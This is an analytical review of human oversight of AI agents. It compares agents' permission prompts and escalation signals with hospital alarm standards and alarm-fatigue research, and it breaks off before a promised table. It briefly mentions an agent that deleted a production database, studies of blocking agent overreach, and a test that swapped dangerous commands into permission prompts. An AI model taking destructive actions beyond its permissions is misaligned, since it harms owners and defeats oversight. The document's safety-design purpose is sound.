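No published experiment appears to have tested people who oversee several AI agents whose signals mean different things. The hospital and vehicle cases make the danger credible, but they don't show how large it is for agents. That depends on how often people switch between products, how often a familiar signal means something different in the new product, and whether anything else catches the mistake. An owner who uses one agent with fixed settings is protected from this confusion, as is a nurse who works in only one hospital.

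Two recent studies of permission prompts are closely related but address other questions. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 16 people used two permission interfaces, completing three of the compared tasks with each. The researchers varied the order so that any habit carried over from the first interface would affect both equally. This makes the comparison fair, but it cancels out the effect of carried-over habits, which is what matters here.

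*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) compared groups that each used only one permission set-up. Among the first 94 participants, people who wrote their own rules blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than those who relied on human approval. The set-up clearly matters, but no participant had to switch between set-ups.

There is more research on how people's trust in one automated system affects their trust in others. Walliser, de Visser and Shaw (2016), in *Application of a System-Wide Trust Strategy when Supervising Multiple Autonomous Agents*, had people supervise four simulated drones that identified targets. When one drone was inaccurate, people also rated the other three as less trustworthy, even though those three were always right. People also spent more time checking images and made less accurate decisions. Jackson (2026),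 in *Exploring System Wide Trust and Dependency Behavior Within an Aviation Environment*, similarly found that people used a perfect drone less when it was paired with an unreliable one.

People can also carry expectations from one task to another when using the same system. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, gave 240 people a simulated AI whose accuracy differed between checking grammar, planning travel and answering questions about images. When people's estimate of its accuracy at the end of one task was 10 points higher, their first estimate for the next task was 3 to 4 points higher. They then corrected their estimates about half as fast as the evidence justified. If people treat separate agents in the same way, an owner who moves from a reliable agent to a poor one will trust the new one too much at first and be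 slow to notice.

An experiment with a simulated smart home gives a reason to be careful about making every agent's signals look the same. In *Enhancing component-specific trust with consumer automated systems through humanness design*, Lopez, Watkins and Pak (2022) had 82 students use a system that automated the lights in four rooms. The automation worked perfectly at first, then became only 60% reliable in one room. When a single voice assistant spoke for all the rooms, trust changed in every room. When each room had an assistant with its own name and voice, trust fell only in the faulty one. In both groups, though, people reduced their use of only the faulty automation, so sharing one assistant affected their trust in the other rooms' automation but not their use of it.

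Making agents look different may not be enough to keep trust in each one separate, either. Lopez and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which four drones differed in colour, size and wing shape, yet a fault in one still affected trust in the others. A sensible compromise would be to give a warning the same meaning everywhere and make it obvious which agent sent it, but that is a guess until someone tests it with agents. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) calls for user studies even on the simpler question of how an agent's statements of confidence affect trust.

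An experiment on mixed products would need four groups, all overseeing agents that make the same mistakes and send the same number of prompts.

| Group | What participants oversee |
|---|---|
| Single | One product throughout |
| Lookalike | Two products whose signals look the same but mean different things |
| Distinct | Two products whose signals look different and mean different things |
| Common | Two products whose signals look the same and mean the same |

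If the Lookalike group stopped fewer wrong deletions than the Single group, mixing products would be harmful. If it also did worse than the Distinct group, the resemblance would be part of the cause, as the theory of negative transfer predicts. The Common group would show how much of the harm a standard removes. The researchers would also have to count the harmless actions people blocked, since someone who blocks everything stops every wrong deletion.

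The study would have to be fairly large. If people using one product stopped 80% of wrong deletions, people using two stopped 70%, and each person faced one such decision, researchers would need about 290 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Giving each person several decisions would reduce that number, but the decisions just after a switch between products matter most because the old habit is strongest then.

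## How a hospital standard fixed alarm sounds and later replaced them

Common signals can help people who switch between products only if those people can learn the signals and tell them apart. Hospitals adopted a common set of alarm sounds that failed this test, and it took more than a decade to get better ones.

The anaesthetist Frank Block led the design of the first set of alarm sounds. *For if the trumpet give an uncertain sound* (Block, 2008) describes how clinicians were confused because devices from different manufacturers could use different sounds for similar events, or similar sounds for unrelated ones. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) addressed this with IEC 60601-1-8, a standard for alarms on nearly all electrical medical equipment, including heart monitors, ventilators and infusion pumps. Compliance is voluntary, but according to *Making it easier to listen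 to clinical alarms* (Edworthy, 2023), manufacturers have a strong reason to comply because they need clearance from the Food and Drug Administration to sell devices in the United States. Judy Edworthy, a psychologist at the University of Plymouth, led the later redesign of the sounds and co-wrote much of the research on them.

### Three levels of urgency

The standard sorts alarms by how soon someone has to act. Its second edition, IEC (2006), gives each level a pattern of sound pulses and a coloured light. An amendment, IEC (2020), adds what each level means for work staff are already doing. The standard's rationale, *Subclause 6.1.2*, explains how soon a patient could come to harm.

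| Priority | What staff should do | Harm if nobody acts | Sound | Light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Interrupt their current work | Within seconds to several minutes | Ten pulses, in two groups of five | Red, flashing quickly |
| Medium | Re-plan their current work | After several to many minutes | Three slower pulses | Yellow, flashing slowly |
| Low | Be aware, and plan future work | After many minutes to hours | One or two pulses, or none | Cyan or yellow, steady |

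A stopped heart is a high-priority problem, high or low blood pressure is usually medium, and the failure of a pump that supplies routine fluids is low. Manufacturers assign the priority through a risk analysis, and the rationale advises them to choose the lowest one the analysis supports. Many devices need no high-priority alarm. If harm could develop too fast for anyone to respond, the rationale recommends an automatic safeguard. An agent that can delete a database in nine seconds, as one did at PocketOS, needs such a safeguard for the same reason.

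Messages that don't warn of a risk, such as a reminder to take the next blood sample, are "advisories". The standard requires them to look and sound different from alarms, so staff don't confuse the two. A laboratory result that needs immediate action counts as an alarm, even though it arrives the same way as a normal result.

The IEC standard does not fix the thresholds that set off an alarm. Hospitals can set their own default limits, for example for heart rate, and individual nurses can't overwrite these defaults. But the standard requires every manual to warn that different defaults on similar equipment in one area can be hazardous. If the defaults differ, one monitor may stay silent at a heart rate that sets off an identical monitor. An owner has the same problem with two agents that ask for help at different levels of confidence.

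### Silenced, switched off or unanswered

Nurses need to stop the noise while they treat a patient, so the standard defines several ways to silence an alarm. "Audio paused" stops the sound for a limited time and "audio off" stops it indefinitely, but both leave the visual alarm on. "Alarm paused" and "alarm off" stop the visual alarm as well. "Acknowledged" silences only the alarms that are active when the nurse presses the button, so a new problem still makes a sound.

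While alarms are paused or off, the device may stop processing the measurements that trigger them. The IEC amendment notes that the device then can't log those alarms. A log with no alarms could therefore mean that the patient was stable or that the device wasn't checking.

The amendment also covers systems that send alarms to staff elsewhere in the hospital and let them reply. A nurse can accept responsibility for an alarm or reject it, and a rejection can send the alarm to someone else. If no reply comes within a set time, the system records the responsibility as "undefined". A lost connection sets off its own technical alarm, so staff don't mistake it for a colleague who isn't answering. A device that can't confirm that alarms arrive, such as a one-way pager, must carry a warning not to rely on it for receiving alarms.

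These rules would suit agents with few changes. The draft CHAP standard for agents already distinguishes a deliberate refusal to decide from a timeout or a crash. A phone notification about a blocked deletion has the same weakness as the pager if the agent can't tell whether the notification arrived.

### Eight melodies with one rhythm

Staff can tell from the priority patterns how urgent a problem is, but not what it is. The standard reserved eight short melodies to identify the problem, one for general use and seven for particular hazards. Manufacturers didn't have to use the melodies, but those that did had to keep their assigned meanings, so the ventilation melody couldn't mean low oxygen on another device. A similar rule for wristbands would have prevented yellow from meaning two things in neighbouring hospitals.

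The table shows the notes of each melody and the everyday sound that the IEC adopted for the same hazard in 2020.

| Hazard | Melody | Sound adopted in 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| General | C C C – C C | None, only the priority pulses |
| Heart and circulation | C E G – G C | Heartbeat |
| Artificial perfusion (a machine pumping blood) | C F♯ C – C F♯ | Churning, bubbling water |
| Ventilation | C A F – A F | One breath in and out |
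| Oxygen | C B A – G F | Irregular dripping |
| Temperature | C D E – F G | Whistling kettle |
| Drug administration | C D G – C D | Shaken pill bottle |
| Power or equipment failure | C C C – C C, dropping from a high C to a low one | Motor that starts and suddenly stops |

Every melody starts on a C and has five notes, three and then two, in the same rhythm. A high-priority alarm plays the melody twice. Only the pitches distinguish the alarm for a failing heart from the one for a failing oxygen supply, so someone who can't follow a tune can't tell them apart by sound. The designers tried to link some melodies to their meanings. For example, the ventilation melody rises and falls like breathing, but few people would guess the connection.

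Edworthy reports that nobody tested the melodies on listeners before the standards committees adopted them. She adds that the standard fixed only the rhythm, so manufacturers could have given each melody its own key or tone quality. They typically didn't, so the alarms were even more alike than the standard required.

Research soon showed that the melodies were hard to learn. Edworthy, Meredith and colleagues (2013) report in *Learning medical alarms whilst performing other tasks* that when Wee and Sanderson (2008) taught the melodies to 22 nurses, only one could identify them all after two training sessions. Nurses with musical training did better, and were better at telling the high-priority version of a melody from the medium-priority one.

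*Learning three sets of alarms for the same medical functions* (Edworthy, Page and colleagues, 2014) compared the melodies with two other sets of sounds. Sounds that worked as metaphors for the hazards were the easiest to learn, but even randomly chosen abstract sounds were easier to learn than the standard's melodies. The random sounds had no connection with the hazards, so they probably did better because they differed more from one another. By then Block himself had said in print that the melodies needed replacing.

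It is less clear how much the melodies harmed patients. Edworthy, Meredith and colleagues point out that a clinician can also look at the patient and the screen, and that an alarm may only need to draw attention to the right device. False alarms were a separate and probably bigger problem. Manufacturers also made little use of the seven specific melodies. Edworthy, Talbot and Martin (2025) write in *Responding to clinical alarms in unfolding simulated clinical scenarios* that devices signal heart, breathing and oxygen problems with the same general alarm. Staff therefore don't confuse the melodies, but they have to work out what is wrong.

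### Testing the replacements

The committees invited Edworthy to develop new sounds. For the first comparison, Edworthy, Reid and colleagues (2017), in *The recognizability and localizability of auditory alarms*, designed four sets to test against the melodies:

- **Word rhythms** matched the syllables of the hazard's name, so "cardiovascular" had six pulses.
- **Simple metaphors** used basic sounds that a cheap speaker could play, such as a falling pitch for power failure.
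- **Auditory icons** resembled what they reported, such as a heartbeat-like drumming for a heart problem.
- **Auditory icons with a pointer** added a short burst of pulses to mark the sound as an alarm.

The researchers randomly assigned 194 people to one set each. Participants heard every sound once with its name, then tried to identify the sounds in ten rounds, with feedback after each answer. People who heard the icons got about 80% right in the first round. People recognised the melodies least often throughout, and they recognised every melody except the general alarm less often than any sound in the other four sets. Adding the pointer to the icons made no significant difference.

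Listeners could confuse the word rhythms for "power down", "perfusion" and "oxygen", because all three have three syllables in English. The words would also have different rhythms in another language, which is a weakness for an international standard.

In a second experiment, 124 people sat in a ring of eight speakers and indicated where each alarm came from. They located the icons and word rhythms more accurately than the melodies. This matters in an intensive care unit, where several patients may have the same kind of monitor. In a follow-up described by Edworthy, people located icons correctly 90% of the time in silence. When they had to do arithmetic with intensive care noise in the background, their accuracy was 75%, about the same as other people had achieved with the melodies in silence and with no other task.

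These volunteers were mostly students and members of the public, so the researchers next tested anaesthetists and nurses in a simulated clinic. Half learned four of the melodies and half learned the four matching icons. Both groups then identified the alarms during two 20-minute patient scenarios. The icon group was faster and more accurate, and reported less frustration.

In their 2025 study, Edworthy and colleagues had 83 online volunteers identify alarms while doing a demanding memory task. Each person learned either three icons or three versions of the old general alarm. In scenarios with about 12 alarms, the icon group identified nearly 11, while the old-alarm group identified between nine and ten. The icon group answered in about 2.9 seconds, compared with 3.6 for the other group.

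That is a modest advantage, and the study is weak evidence about hospital staff. The participants came from a university's volunteer pool and had an average age of 20. The tones were new variants made for the study, so it didn't compare the icons with the old melodies. Edworthy had led the redesign and now represents Britain on the committee for the next edition, according to the paper's disclosure. She also co-wrote the study that tested anaesthetists in a simulation. Other researchers had shown independently that the melodies were hard to learn, but most of the evidence for these icons comes from people involved in developing them. The consistent results make it likely that icons are easier to recognise, but none of these tests examined whether they help patients.

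### Three ways to comply

The IEC published the amendment with the new sounds in July 2020, after all 15 voting members of its partner organisation, ISO, had approved it. The amendment gives manufacturers three ways to comply. They can use the icons, or a different technology, such as a synthesised voice, if they validate it, for example by testing it with users in a real or simulated clinic. They can also keep using plain tones that follow the priority patterns, with or without the old melodies.

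Edworthy describes the second option as a contest, in which manufacturers may use their own sounds if they show they are better than the standard's. For comparison, the standard now includes a table of how well people learned, located and heard each icon. The table also shows which icons are weak, such as the one for artificial perfusion, which is harder to learn than the heartbeat.

This performance clause lets manufacturers use a different signal when the common one is bad. However, a sound can do better in a test and still make the ward more confusing. If three manufacturers each develop a set that people learn slightly faster than the icons, a nurse who uses all three devices has three sets to learn. A test in which each person learns only one set, like the 2017 comparison, can't detect this added burden. For agents, a company that wants to replace a common warning should have to test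 its own version on people who also use other products.

The committees left speech out of the common set, although spoken alarms have sometimes done better than icons. A global standard would have had to pick a language, probably English, and the devices of the time had trouble reproducing speech. Patients and visitors would also have understood every alarm. Shin, Grant and colleagues (2025), in *Improved pointer in auditory alarms enhances response accuracy*, add that spoken alerts take longer to process and are less reliable in noisy places.

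Most of these objections don't apply to an agent's messages. The owner normally reads the messages on a screen, in a language they already use with the agent, and is usually the person who should understand them. A standard for agents can therefore rely on words and use a symbol or colour only to attract attention.

### Slow replacement

The first edition of the standard, IEC (2003), already contained reserved melodies. The IEC replaced them in 2020, 17 years later and 14 years after the 2006 edition that the research criticised. It had amended the standard in 2012, but only to adjust details such as how quickly each pulse may reach full volume. It began work on the next amendment in 2015 and agreed on a list of 20 issues in 2016. The committee then recommended that countries wait at least three years after publication before making the 2020 changes mandatory, to give manufacturers time to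 redesign and test their products.

Adoption of the icons has also been slow. Hunn, Nöthiger and colleagues wrote in *User-Centered Redesign of Monitoring Alarms* (November 2025) that neither icons nor voice alerts were yet in use in clinical patient monitoring. Edworthy and colleagues blame the slow adoption partly on users, who expect alarms to sound a certain way.

The standard also makes it easy for manufacturers to keep the old melodies. The consolidated text, IEC (2006) with its amendments, lists them in one annex and the new sounds in the next. The amendment only recommends that any device able to store several sets of sounds include the icons. It uses the word "should", although Edworthy wrote in 2023 that such devices must include them.

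Progress on the next edition is uncertain. When the IEC published the amendment, it planned a new edition for some time after 2024. The Serbian standards institute's catalogue entry for IEC (2006) lists a committee draft as abandoned and the existing standard as under periodic review since October 2025. The entry includes no reason, and a committee can start a new draft, so the revision may be delayed rather than over.

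Manufacturers can still change their tones. Philips softened the alarms on its patient monitors. Hunn and colleagues tested 77 anaesthesia staff at a Zurich hospital before the change and again after they had used the new sounds for at least four months. Philips had no part in the study. Each time, the staff heard nine alarms and said how urgent each one was.

| Priority | Correct with the old sounds | Correct with the softened sounds |
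|---|---|---|
| High | 81% | 89% |
| Medium | 81% | 62% |
| Low | 95% | 88% |

After the change, staff more often mistook medium-priority alarms for low-priority ones, yet 71% preferred the new sounds. Staff had used the old sounds for much longer, which may explain part of the increase in mistakes, and the study had no comparison group that kept the old sounds. Even so, if an agent's maker measured only whether users liked a new warning, it could easily miss that they understood it less well.

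### Urgency and cause as separate signals

The three priority levels have lasted much better than the melodies. In the 2017 comparison, people recognised the medium-priority sound 95% of the time and the low-priority one 82%, whichever set they were learning. In Zurich, however, experienced staff misjudged about one in five high-priority alarms even with familiar sounds. Three levels are still much easier to learn than eight melodies, and the IEC kept the levels when it adopted the icons.

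The new sounds also separate urgency from cause. The icon identifies the problem, and a pointer inside it indicates the urgency with five fast pulses or three slower ones. Designers can therefore improve one without changing the other. Shin and colleagues tested a pointer for blood pressure alarms that also indicated whether the pressure was rising or falling. Among 26 clinicians and 19 students, accuracy rose from 80% to 90%. If a single sound had conveyed both urgency and cause, staff would have had to relearn the whole set after each such improvement.

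A standard for agents could similarly have one field for how serious a request is and another for its reason, such as doubt, danger or missing authority. But it shouldn't copy the hospital standard's definition of priority, which depends on how soon harm occurs if nobody responds. A patient can get worse while an alarm goes unanswered, but a database is usually safe while an agent waits for permission to wipe it. The harm comes from granting permission by mistake, so the prompt should show how much damage the action could do and whether anyone could undo it. Time matters more when an agent reports something already going wrong, such as a website that is losing orders.

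The categories need testing as well as the signals. The hospital alarm categories date from the 1980s, when researchers grouped hazards roughly by the ways a patient might die. Staff don't always think in these terms. A problem with a ventilator could set off the ventilation, oxygen or heart alarm, and a nurse might find it more useful to know that the ventilator needs attention. *Classifying alarms* (2017) proposes sorting alarms at three levels of detail, and the standard now describes a procedure for finding better categories. Researchers could check whether agents' owners can tell "I may be wrong" from "I am not authorised" before anyone designs symbols for these messages.

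Such tests take little time compared with replacing a standard. The 2017 learning experiment took each participant 30 to 60 minutes, or about 100 to 200 hours for all 194, and a similar experiment before 2003 would have exposed the problem with the melodies. Makers of agents can replace a bad warning faster than hospitals can replace equipment because they only have to update their software, but users would still have to unlearn the old warning.

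## How frequent false alarms wear down attention in hospitals

A nurse who recognises an alarm at once may still be slow to answer it if most alarms are false. When a danger is rare, even a good detector produces mostly false alarms. Suppose a monitor makes 10,000 checks and the patient is in danger in 100 of them. If the monitor detects 95% of the dangerous cases and wrongly flags 10% of the safe ones, it raises 95 true alarms and 990 false ones, so only about 9% of its alarms are true. If the danger were ten times rarer, fewer than 1% of the alarms would be true.

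Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995) point out that this happens even with very sensitive detectors and very strict thresholds, and that operators often respond slowly or not at all as a result. Wickens and Colcombe (2007) explain in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display of Traffic Information* that the threshold sets the balance between misses and false alerts, so a stricter one reduces false alarms but misses more dangers. If a stricter setting flagged only 2% of the safe cases but detected only 80% of the dangerous ones, 29% of alarms would be true, and the monitor would miss 20 dangers instead of five. Only a better detector can reduce false alarms without missing more dangers.

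### A month of alarms

Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014), in *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, recorded every monitor alarm from 77 intensive care beds at a San Francisco hospital for 31 days. The monitors produced 2,558,760 alarms for 461 patients. Most were silent text messages, but 381,560 made a sound, which works out to 187 audible alarms per bed per day, or about one every eight minutes.

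Four nurse scientists then compared all 12,671 alarms for six abnormal heart rhythms with the recorded signals and, where necessary, the patient's records. They found that 88.8% were false, meaning that the patient didn't have the rhythm the monitor reported. The rate ranged from 32.3% for ventricular fibrillation, in which the heart quivers instead of pumping, to 96.7% for a slow rhythm called ventricular bradycardia.

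A single patient produced 45% of these alarms, so the overall figure reflects what staff were exposed to better than it reflects a typical patient. This patient's heartbeat gave a weak signal in most of the monitor's leads (its electrical views of the heart) but a clear one in another, which the software didn't use. In more than 90% of all false alarms for a stopped or pausing heart, the researchers could see a heartbeat in at least one lead, so the monitors were already collecting the information that would have prevented these alarms. An agent makes the same kind of mistake if it asks whether a database is live when it could safely look up the answer.

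A true alarm may also need no action. The researchers confirmed 168 alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a fast rhythm that can be fatal, not counting those from one patient whose implanted device corrected each episode. Only 12 of the episodes lasted 30 seconds, the point at which guidelines recommend treatment, but all 12 were life-threatening. Accelerated ventricular rhythm, which guidelines advise against treating, set off 4,361 audible alarms. Hu (2019), in *An algorithm strategy for precise patient monitoring in a connected healthcare enterprise*, reports that colleagues later searched patients' charts and found no sign that staff had responded even to the true ones.

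### Different ranks for the same event

The monitors had four ranks of alarm for a patient's condition: "crisis" (three beeps, repeated continually), "warning" (two beeps), "advisory" (one beep) and "message" (silent text). The default settings listed by Drew and colleagues show that the hospital had changed the manufacturer's ranking of several events.

| Event | Factory setting | Hospital setting |
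|---|---|---|
| Three to five fast ventricular beats in a row | Crisis | Advisory |
| Ventricular bradycardia | Crisis | Warning |
| Accelerated ventricular rhythm | Message | Warning |
| Three seconds without a heartbeat | Message | Warning |
| Atrial fibrillation (an irregular rhythm) | Message | Advisory |

The hospital also lowered the upper heart rate limit from 150 beats a minute to 130, so a rate of 140 would set off a warning there but not on a monitor with factory settings.

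Some of these differences reflect disagreement about what nurses need to know. Accelerated ventricular rhythm is harmless, but another hospital ranked it as a crisis, with continual beeping, so that nurses would be sure to see it. The San Francisco hospital made it a silent message after the study, expecting this to remove more than 4,000 audible alarms a month.

The international alarm standard defines what each priority means but lets manufacturers and hospitals decide which events get each priority. The same could happen with agent products if they all adopted a "high risk" label but applied it to different commands. To prevent that, a standard would have to list at least some of the actions that belong at each level.

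### Whether false alarms slow nurses down

In 2010, a patient died after several low heart rate alarms that nobody working on the unit recalled hearing. Federal investigators attributed the death partly to alarm fatigue. To learn how often alarm fatigue occurs, researchers at a children's hospital in Philadelphia filmed nurses at work.

The first study, *Association between exposure to nonactionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time* (Bonafide and colleagues, 2015), recorded 36 nurses and 40 patients for 210 hours. Of the alarms about patients' conditions, only 12.9% in intensive care and 1.0% on an ordinary ward needed any action. The researchers then estimated how long nurses took to come and check on potentially critical alarms that sounded when no clinician was in the room. They compared these times by how many alarms from the same patient had needed no action in the previous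 two hours.

| Earlier alarms that needed no action | Response time in intensive care | Response time on the ward |
|---|---|---|
| 0–29 | 2.8 minutes | 7.7 minutes |
| 30–79 | 5.3 minutes | 11.5 minutes |
| 80 or more | 8.5 minutes | 15.6 minutes |

This is what alarm fatigue would look like, but the study was too small to adjust for how busy the nurses were or how ill the patients were. A nurse with a difficult second patient might respond slowly for reasons unrelated to earlier alarms. Most alarms also sent a text to the nurse's phone, but it gave only the room number and the word "monitor", so a nurse in another room couldn't tell whether a heart had stopped or a sensor had slipped.

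A larger study by the same group did adjust for such factors, and the effect disappeared. It covered 38 nurses, 100 children and 11,745 alarms, of which just 50 needed action, according to Healio's *Nurse response time to alarms varies based on intuition* (2017). The number of unnecessary alarms in the previous two hours made no difference to response times. Other things made a large difference:

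- Nurses with one patient responded in 3.5 minutes, and those with more than two took 10.6.
- They responded in 5.5 minutes if an earlier alarm had required them to intervene, and in 10.7 if none had.
- They took 6.3 minutes when no family member was in the room and 11.7 when one was.
- They responded to alarms for a lethal heart rhythm in 1.2 minutes and to others in 10.4.

HealthExec's *Nurse response times vary with pediatric monitor alarms* reports that response times also rose by 15% with each hour of a shift. If that increase compounds, a nurse takes about twice as long to respond after five hours as at the start of the shift.

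The second study deserves more weight because it was larger and better controlled. It suggests that nurses use what they know about the patient to judge how likely an alarm is to matter, and that workload and tiredness slow them down. It doesn't rule out alarm fatigue, because, as Bonafide and his colleagues suggested, years of unnecessary alarms may matter more than those in the last two hours. Nurses in their first year responded in half the time of more experienced ones (4.4 minutes against 8.8), which fits that idea. But experienced nurses may also be better at recognising which alarms can wait.

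### Matching responses to reliability

Laboratory experiments can separate the effect of an alarm's reliability from the effects of workload and illness. In *Human Probability Matching Behavior In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) gave 138 students a demanding task and interrupted them with alarms that were true 25%, 50% or 75% of the time. About 90% of the students matched their response rate to the alarms' reliability, answering roughly a quarter of them when a quarter were true. The rest used an all-or-none strategy.

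Matching could undo much of the benefit of a sensitive detector. The table shows the effect of matching on the 10,000 imagined checks, 100 of them dangerous, if people can't tell true alarms from false ones.

| Detector | True alarms | False alarms | Share true | True alarms answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original: detects 95%, flags 10% of safe cases | 95 | 990 | 9% | 8 |
| Stricter threshold: detects 80%, flags 2% | 80 | 198 | 29% | 23 |
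| Better detector: detects 95%, flags 1% | 95 | 99 | 49% | 47 |

The stricter threshold misses 15 more dangers than the original, but people deal with almost three times as many dangers. Real nurses would do better than this because they know their patients and can read the monitor. The students' alarms were also never less than 25% reliable. But *Detecting False Alarms by Analyzing Alarm-Context Information* (Fernandes, Miles and Lucena, 2020) cites a report that people answer about 10% of alarms if they believe 10% are true.

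Matching is rarely the best strategy. If ignoring a real danger is 20 times as bad as an unnecessary check, a person should answer every alarm even when only 9% are true, because ignoring an alarm is, on average, 1.8 times as bad as an unnecessary check. But that assumes people have time to answer them all, which is doubtful at 187 alarms per bed per day.

### What reduces the number of alarms

One remedy is to fit the alarm limits to the patient. In Drew and colleagues' study, a patient with persistent atrial fibrillation had a heart rate averaging 130 to 135, just above the limit of 130. The monitor alternated between alarms for the fibrillation and for the high rate, averaging one every 17 seconds for six days. The nurse could have raised the limit to 150 and set the fibrillation alarm to silent, but changed neither setting.

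*Understanding heart rate alarm adjustment in the intensive care units* (Fidler, Pelter and colleagues, 2017) examined heart rate alarms from the same 77 beds. Staff adjusted the limits for only 51% of the patients who had such alarms, and the first change typically came after 17.9 hours. The change was also usually too small. The median adjustment raised the upper limit by five beats per minute and lowered the lower limit by one. These changes didn't reduce the alarms. In one case, a nurse lowered the lower limit from 50 to 48, and the monitor raised 41 more alarms in the next 2.6 hours.

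Caution may explain some of the small changes, but the monitors are also hard to use. In *Improving the Safety, Effectiveness, and Efficiency of Clinical Alarm Systems*, Sowan, Staggers and colleagues (2021) asked 30 intensive care nurses to perform 40 common tasks on a different make of monitor. There were only two tasks at which all 30 nurses succeeded. Only 16 managed to turn off the alarms for atrial fibrillation and irregular heart rate.

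Delaying alarms works without any effort from the nurse, because many alarms end by themselves. In one cardiac unit, Drew and colleagues counted 6,196 alarms for a change in the heart signal that can indicate poor blood supply. The change matters clinically only if it lasts at least a minute, and 91% of the alarms were shorter, so waiting a minute would have removed nearly all of these false alarms. But waiting 30 seconds to signal ventricular tachycardia would be dangerous, because every episode that lasted that long was a cardiac arrest. A ten-second delay would still have removed 85% of the true alarms for that rhythm. The right delay therefore depends on how quickly the patient could come to harm.

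Hospitals can also silence or disable whole categories of alarms. *Changes in Default Alarm Settings and Standard In-Service are Insufficient* describes a project that turned off ten kinds of alarm or tone on a cardiac unit, added a ten-second delay to an oxygen alarm and lowered the volume of the yellow alarms. These changes and a training session were not enough to reduce alarm fatigue. Sowan and colleagues report that nurses complained the monitors were too complicated to manage.

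### Fewer alarms, faster responses and safer patients

Hospitals have repeatedly cut the number of alarms. Fernandes and colleagues cite reductions of 18.5% to 89% from various measures. A March 2026 study in Kenya, *Evaluation of Pulse Oximetry Alarm Fatigue and the Impact of SpO2 Thresholds*, projects that modest changes to alarm limits and delays could bring a busy newborn unit below 10 oxygen alarms a day. Fewer alarms don't necessarily mean that nurses respond faster or that patients are safer.

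*Improving nurses’ alarm-management performance with a behavioral reminder* (2026) compared two groups of nurses working under the same alarm-management programme, one of which also used a simple reminder of what the programme had taught. Response times fell by about 15% to 23% in the group with the reminder and didn't improve in the other. The reminder may therefore have changed how nurses responded without changing what the monitors did. Faster responses are promising, but they help patients only if the alarms need a response.

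There is much less evidence about effects on patients. Philips' *Time series evaluation of improvement interventions to reduce alarm notifications* (2026) summarises a project at a children's hospital that cut initial notifications from 71 to 22 per monitored bed per day, with no change in safety outcomes such as medical emergencies. Philips sells patient monitors, though independent researchers had published the study in a medical journal. The result is reassuring, but it doesn't show that patients became safer, and a study can easily miss a small increase in harm because serious emergencies are rare.

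A randomised trial of a different kind of alarm, the mobilisation alarm, did measure harm directly. These alarms alert hospital staff when a patient at risk of falling gets up. Pu, Stephen and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the effectiveness of mobilisation alarms to prevent hospital falls using disinvestment*, randomly assigned 18 Australian wards to reduce or stop their use of these alarms, and compared falls before and after the change.

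Before the trial, hospital representatives agreed that an increase of up to two falls per 1,000 bed days would be acceptable, given the costs of the alarms. With fewer alarms, the estimated increase was 0.22, and the researchers could narrowly rule out an increase above two. With no alarms, the estimate was 0.90, but the true increase could have been as high as 3.68, so it remains uncertain whether removing them all is safe. Patients on the wards with no alarms did report less sleep disturbance. Many wards didn't keep to their assigned level of alarm use, which makes differences harder to detect. The trial supports removing some of these alarms, but it doesn't show that reducing heart monitor alarms is safe.

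A review by Ong, Vidanes and colleagues (2026), *Reducing Noise and Alarm Burden in Adult Intensive Care Units*, found that some measures improved noise and alarm figures, but there was limited evidence that they made patients safer. Another review, *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* (2026), warns that reducing the total number of alarms isn't enough if important signals arrive late or staff have to watch patients more closely to compensate. Agent developers could make the same mistake if they count the prompts they removed but not the harmful actions that then went through.

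### Whether shared priority levels would help

Standard sounds or labels can't reduce the number of false alarms, because the thresholds and detectors cause them. Of the 12,671 rhythm alarms in San Francisco, 11,251 were false, and they would still have been false if nurses had recognised every alarm perfectly. But shared priority levels could help nurses decide which alarms to answer first.

There is some evidence that frequent false alarms wear down attention in hospitals. In *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department*, Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues (2025) studied three Swedish emergency departments that used the same monitors, with the same three alarm levels and similar alarm limits. In two months the monitors raised 396,011 alarms, about 85% of them for technical problems such as a loose sensor. Staff typically confirmed severe alarms about a patient's condition in 11 seconds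 and less severe ones in 132 seconds.

Staff also slowed down less in confirming severe alarms than lesser ones when the department was noisy. For every 100 extra alarms an hour, the typical time to confirm a severe alarm rose by less than a second, compared with about 21 seconds for a lesser one. Staff seem to have kept responding quickly to severe alarms by letting the others wait, as a priority system is meant to ensure.

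However, part of the gap may come from the monitors' rules, because staff had to confirm severe alarms at the bedside, while lesser ones went quiet if the patient's readings returned to normal. Confirming an alarm also isn't the same as treating the patient, and the researchers couldn't tell which alarms were true. They also didn't compare these departments with any that lacked shared levels.

A high rank also doesn't make an alarm reliable. The figures from Drew and colleagues let us compare the three rhythms the hospital ranked as crises with the three it ranked as warnings.

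| Rank | Alarms checked | True | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crisis | 4,811 | 869 | 18% |
| Warning | 7,860 | 536 | 7% |

The ranking was useful because a nurse who answered the crisis alarms first would find a real problem more than twice as often. But about four in five crisis alarms were false. If nurses matched their response rate to the share of these alarms that were real, they would answer fewer than one in five of the hospital's most urgent alarms.

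Low-priority alarms can also include many that nobody needs. *Reducing Alarm Burden in a Level IV Neonatal Intensive Care Unit* describes a newborn unit where 94% of oxygen alarms were yellow, the less urgent colour, and two thirds of those stopped before anyone silenced them. Staff could tell from the colour that these alarms could wait, but a longer delay before each alarm sounded might have prevented many of them.

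Shared signal levels for agents would therefore need a measure of reliability as well as a definition. An agent's maker could publish how often the signals at each level turned out to need a person, along with the error rate for decisions the agent didn't escalate. The first rate would show whether a "high risk" label is usually wrong. Comparing the two would show whether a maker had made its label more reliable by raising fewer warnings and missing more dangers.

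## Why people stop reading agents' permission prompts

Almost all permission prompts concern something harmless, a problem they share with hospital alarms. In 2026 Anthropic tested whether developers would notice an exception. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company to do coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not that the evaluation was about their answer to this prompt. Nothing dangerous ran if they approved it.

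Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. The classifier that reviews actions in Claude Code's auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The rest of this table follows from Anthropic's figures for how often only the tester or only the classifier caught the command.

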